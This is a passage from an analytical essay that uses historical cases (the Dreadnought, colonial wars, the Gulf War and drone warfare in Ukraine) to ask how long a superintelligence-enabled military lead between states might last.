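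A government willing to attack first might have gained more from those three years. Admiral John Fisher, who was responsible for *Dreadnought*, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king reportedly told him he must be mad. Britain instead used its lead to build more ships, much as Truman's government used its nuclear monopoly to build more bombs.

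*Dreadnought* also made older battleships less valuable, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Britain's breakthrough therefore gave Germany a better chance of catching up. Superintelligence could erode the United States' naval lead in the same way. The United States has the most large aircraft carriers, so it would lose the most if AI-designed weapons made them too vulnerable to use.

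The ship did not change what the two countries could do to each other. Submarines were the more serious threat to Britain. The French navy had done much of the early work on them, and the German navy used them to sink merchant ships.

### Gunboats and machine guns against non-industrial states

Britain fought the First Opium War (1839–1842) after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Its forces included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could move against the wind, enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships within range of Chinese forts. Fewer than a hundred British soldiers and sailors died in combat, although disease killed many more. Estimates of Chinese casualties vary widely but run into the thousands.

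In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut a main route for grain to Beijing. The next month the Chinese government signed a treaty in which it gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain wanted trade on its own terms, and it got this by threatening Chinese cities and food supplies, without trying to conquer a country of about 400 million people.

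By the end of the century the gap was wider. On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, about 26,000 troops under General Herbert Kitchener fought some 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state. Kitchener had modern rifles, artillery, gunboats and Maxim machine guns. His army had 48 killed and fewer than 400 wounded. About 11,000 Mahdists were killed, roughly 230 for each of Kitchener's dead. Britain then controlled Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) quotes a verse from the same year in which Hilaire Belloc mocked the confidence that such victories produced: "we have got the Maxim and they have not."

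Machine guns explain only part of the result at Omdurman. The Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army in 1883 and captured Khartoum from a British general in 1885, but now they faced an opponent whose industrial economy could deliver an army to their capital. Kitchener spent more than two years advancing up the Nile before the battle and built a railway across the desert to supply his army. About two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. The Modern War Institute lists steamships, railways, the telegraph and antimalarial drugs among the inventions that let Europeans move inland from their coastal settlements.

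Some non-industrial states escaped conquest. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers and defeated an Italian army of about 17,000 at Adwa in March 1896. Japan, which had to open its ports after American warships arrived in 1853, built a modern state and navy and defeated Russia in 1905. This took about fifty years, during which no great power tried to conquer Japan.

The colonial powers understood that such purchases could close the gap. In the Brussels Act of 1890, they agreed to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of Africa. American limits on exports of advanced chips follow a similar logic, although chips become outdated faster than the rifles of 1890 did.

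### The Gulf War and the wars that followed

American forces' lead over Iraq in 1991 came from satellites, stealth aircraft and guided weapons. The 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and about 150 Americans died in combat.

The war relied less on new weapons than it seemed to. Guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the munitions that American aircraft dropped. Krepinevich points out that American forces used about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as they had used over Southeast Asia in 1972. He considers the war an early sign of a revolution, like the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, when nearly 500 British tanks broke the German lines within hours. British generals had not expected the breakthrough and had no plan to exploit it.

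Iraqi mistakes also made American weapons more effective. In a 1996 article, Biddle argued that the attackers' very low losses came from superior technology combined with a large difference in skill. Iraqi crews, for instance, piled sand around their tanks above ground, which showed the Americans where they were and did little to stop a shell. A more skilful army would probably still have lost, but it would have killed more of its attackers.

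In later wars the same advantages defeated governments quickly but settled much less. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks in 2001, and Saddam Hussein's government fell even faster in 2003, but both victories led to the long occupations that Weisiger describes. Opponents also found ways to counter these advantages. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile system designed around 1960.

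According to Wirtz, the strategist Colin Gray predicted in 1996 that the American advantage would not last. Gray expected enemies to stop fighting in the way that had failed. He also thought technology from civilian companies would spread quickly, and that an army dependent on information would suffer more from losing it.

Gray was right about the direction, but the process was slow. The F-117 became operational in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, did not enter service until about 2017. This lead of about 34 years over other great powers is evidence that such leads don't always close quickly. The usual explanation is that the Soviet Union collapsed and China was still poor, so no rival had both the means and the urgency to catch up. If that is right, a future rival could also lack the means.

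During those years the United States never tested its lead in a war with Russia or China. The limits on force changed for Iraq and Serbia, which had no nuclear weapons.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones have produced the fastest exchange of measures and countermeasures in any of these cases. At first both armies relied on commercial quadcopters that used standard radio frequencies. Each side jammed those frequencies, and within months operators received software that let them switch to others, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). Engineers then built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio link. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum* reports that Ukraine hangs nets over its supply roads to catch Russian drones, and moves many troops and supplies at night or in bad weather.

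Russia's long-range drones started a second contest. Ukrainians fixed mobile phones to poles and trees to listen for the engines, then built dedicated sensors. They later added cheap interceptor drones with some AI guidance, mainly from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, one of the three men who proposed MAIM. Russia has interceptors too. Meduza concludes that Ukraine still cannot protect its troops or its rear, despite its layered defence.

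Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that these changes amount to a new revolution. He reports that Ukraine made and used 4 million drones in 2025, and that drone units make up 20 percent of its military personnel but inflict more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. Both armies modify their equipment within months or weeks, sometimes days.

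A later figure is lower, at about 70 percent. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or seriously wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them to drones, according to the Kyiv Independent. All these numbers come from one side of the war. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to claim as many hits as possible, although officials check the videos. Even if the true share were only half, drones would still have replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties.

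The effect on movement is easier to confirm, because Russian observers describe it too. In Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025), the Russian analyst Ruslan Pukhov says neither army can gather large forces at the front or in the 10 to 15 kilometres behind it. By September 2026 the Ukrainian military spokesman put the depth of this zone at 20 kilometres. Small groups of soldiers now try to slip forward where tank columns would once have attacked.

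Weather still matters in drone warfare. On 13 November 2026, Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

The lead in drones has changed hands more than once. Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) judged in May that Ukraine had regained the overall lead, that Russian gains were close to zero and that Ukraine was cautiously using armoured vehicles in small attacks again. Russia kept attacking, and in October it suffered its highest monthly losses of the war, according to Rushton's *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (2026). A NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) said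 that about 50,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded each month since September, and that Russia was accepting rising losses for ever smaller advances. It had lost 455,000 soldiers since January and recruited about 415,000.

Zagorodnyuk can point out that armies in Ukraine fight very differently from those of 2021, while Biddle can point out that the result so far, a stalemate with heavy losses, would have been familiar to a general in 1916. Drones did change one limit on force by making it harder for either army to take ground, though Zagorodnyuk thinks this advantage for defenders may not last.

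AI could end the stalemate at the front. Meduza notes that every drone still needs at least one human operator, and that trained operators are scarce. If software could find and attack targets by itself, the number of drones in the air would depend more on factory output than on the number of operators. Attackers might then overwhelm a defence, or defenders might make the danger zone behind the front even deeper.

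### Narrow gaps and wide ones

| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | What it won | Did the limits on force change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought*, from 1906 | One type of ship, between industrial powers | About 3 years | Time to build more ships | No |
| Industrial against non-industrial states, 1839 to 1900 | A whole economy | Decades, and about 50 years for Japan | Trade and territory in China, rule over most of Africa | Yes, most weaker states could no longer stop an invasion |
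| Precision weapons and stealth, from 1991 | 20 to 30 years over Iraq, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | More than 25 years in stealth | Quick victories, little lasting control | Only for states without nuclear weapons |
| Drones in Ukraine, from 2022 | Small, and it changes hands | Weeks or months | Heavy enemy losses, little land | Yes, attacking became harder for both |

Leads in military technology between great powers usually closed within a few years, but very wide gaps between societies often ended in conquest. Krepinevich finds that no competitor held a long monopoly in the military revolutions of the previous two centuries. He adds that even a brief monopoly can decide a war, as in France's defeat in 1940.

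The machines of the Industrial Revolution gave Britain a brief lead over Germany and gave both countries an overwhelming lead in Africa. Modern War Institute observes that Europe's great powers became more evenly matched as each industrialised. Germany differed from the Mahdist state because it could make such machines itself before anyone attacked it.

For AI, this means the second country's ability to catch up matters as much as the size of the first country's lead. China makes its own advanced models and has enormous factories, so its gap with the United States is currently narrow. The gap could become wide if AI began to speed up AI research, if robots multiplied in only one of the two countries, or if China could not get enough chips. Russia lacks such an industry and might face a wide gap much sooner.

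Even then, the colonial comparison would miss an important difference, because a nuclear-armed state that fell as far behind as China in 1842 or the Mahdists in 1898 could still retaliate, unless AI took that ability away. Neither China nor the Mahdists could harm London.

The military gap between Europe and Africa also took generations to develop. A superintelligence might have to create an equally large one in a few years, while rivals watched and had strong reasons to interfere.

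### How far to trust the comparison

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Krepinevich's ten would not be much better. Suppose none of the ten had given one state lasting dominance over its peers, and each was an independent test with the same chance of doing so. By the usual 95 percent standard, the chance that the next one would do so could still be as high as 26 percent. The real cases are even less informative, because they overlap and later armies learned from earlier ones.

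Historians also tend to choose technologies that turned out to matter. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* repeats Biddle's list of six inventions whose effects people overestimated at the time: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Contemporaries expected several of these to make war impossible or very short, though some are odd choices for a list of overestimated inventions.

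A weapon can have no direct counter and still fail to win a war. The Hill mentions Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles, which killed far fewer people in Britain than ordinary bombing had. Nobody could shoot down a V-2 in flight, but the missile was too inaccurate and too expensive to do enough damage, and Germany lost. A weapon designed by a superintelligence could also be unstoppable yet matter little if its owner could not make enough of them.

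The distinction between narrow and wide gaps can help predict outcomes only if an analyst measures the gap before the fighting. It would be circular to call the gap at Omdurman wide because the Mahdists lost, or the one at Adwa narrow because the Ethiopians won. The obvious measures can also mislead. Krepinevich puts Japan's economy in 1941 at less than 20 percent of America's, and perhaps closer to 10 percent, yet Japan's navy won a series of victories in the first months of the war.

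Wirtz notes that Gray warned against dubious historical analogies, including his own. The most serious doubt about comparing superintelligent AI with ships, guns or drones is that these technologies, like the atomic bomb, could not help to invent their successors.

A few earlier technologies helped their owners pull further ahead. Krepinevich describes a snowball effect with early artillery, in which rich states used cannon to subdue weaker neighbours, then used their wealth to buy more cannon. This helped centralise power in France and Spain. The advantage shrank in the sixteenth century, when engineers responded with low, thick fortifications that could hold out for months.

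The Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel to AI. Murray (2021) writes that it supplied growing amounts of energy that did not depend on wind, water or muscle, and that several revolutions in military affairs accompanied it. Machines also helped to build better machines. Britain had this advantage first and tried to keep it, forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater memorised the design of English spinning machines, sailed to the United States in 1789 and built them there. By 1900 the United States and Germany both made more steel than Britain.

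That took more than a century, and a country trying to catch up with a superintelligence might have far less time. But Slater could take only what he remembered, while a spy who copied a superintelligence would also gain its ability to invent new technology.
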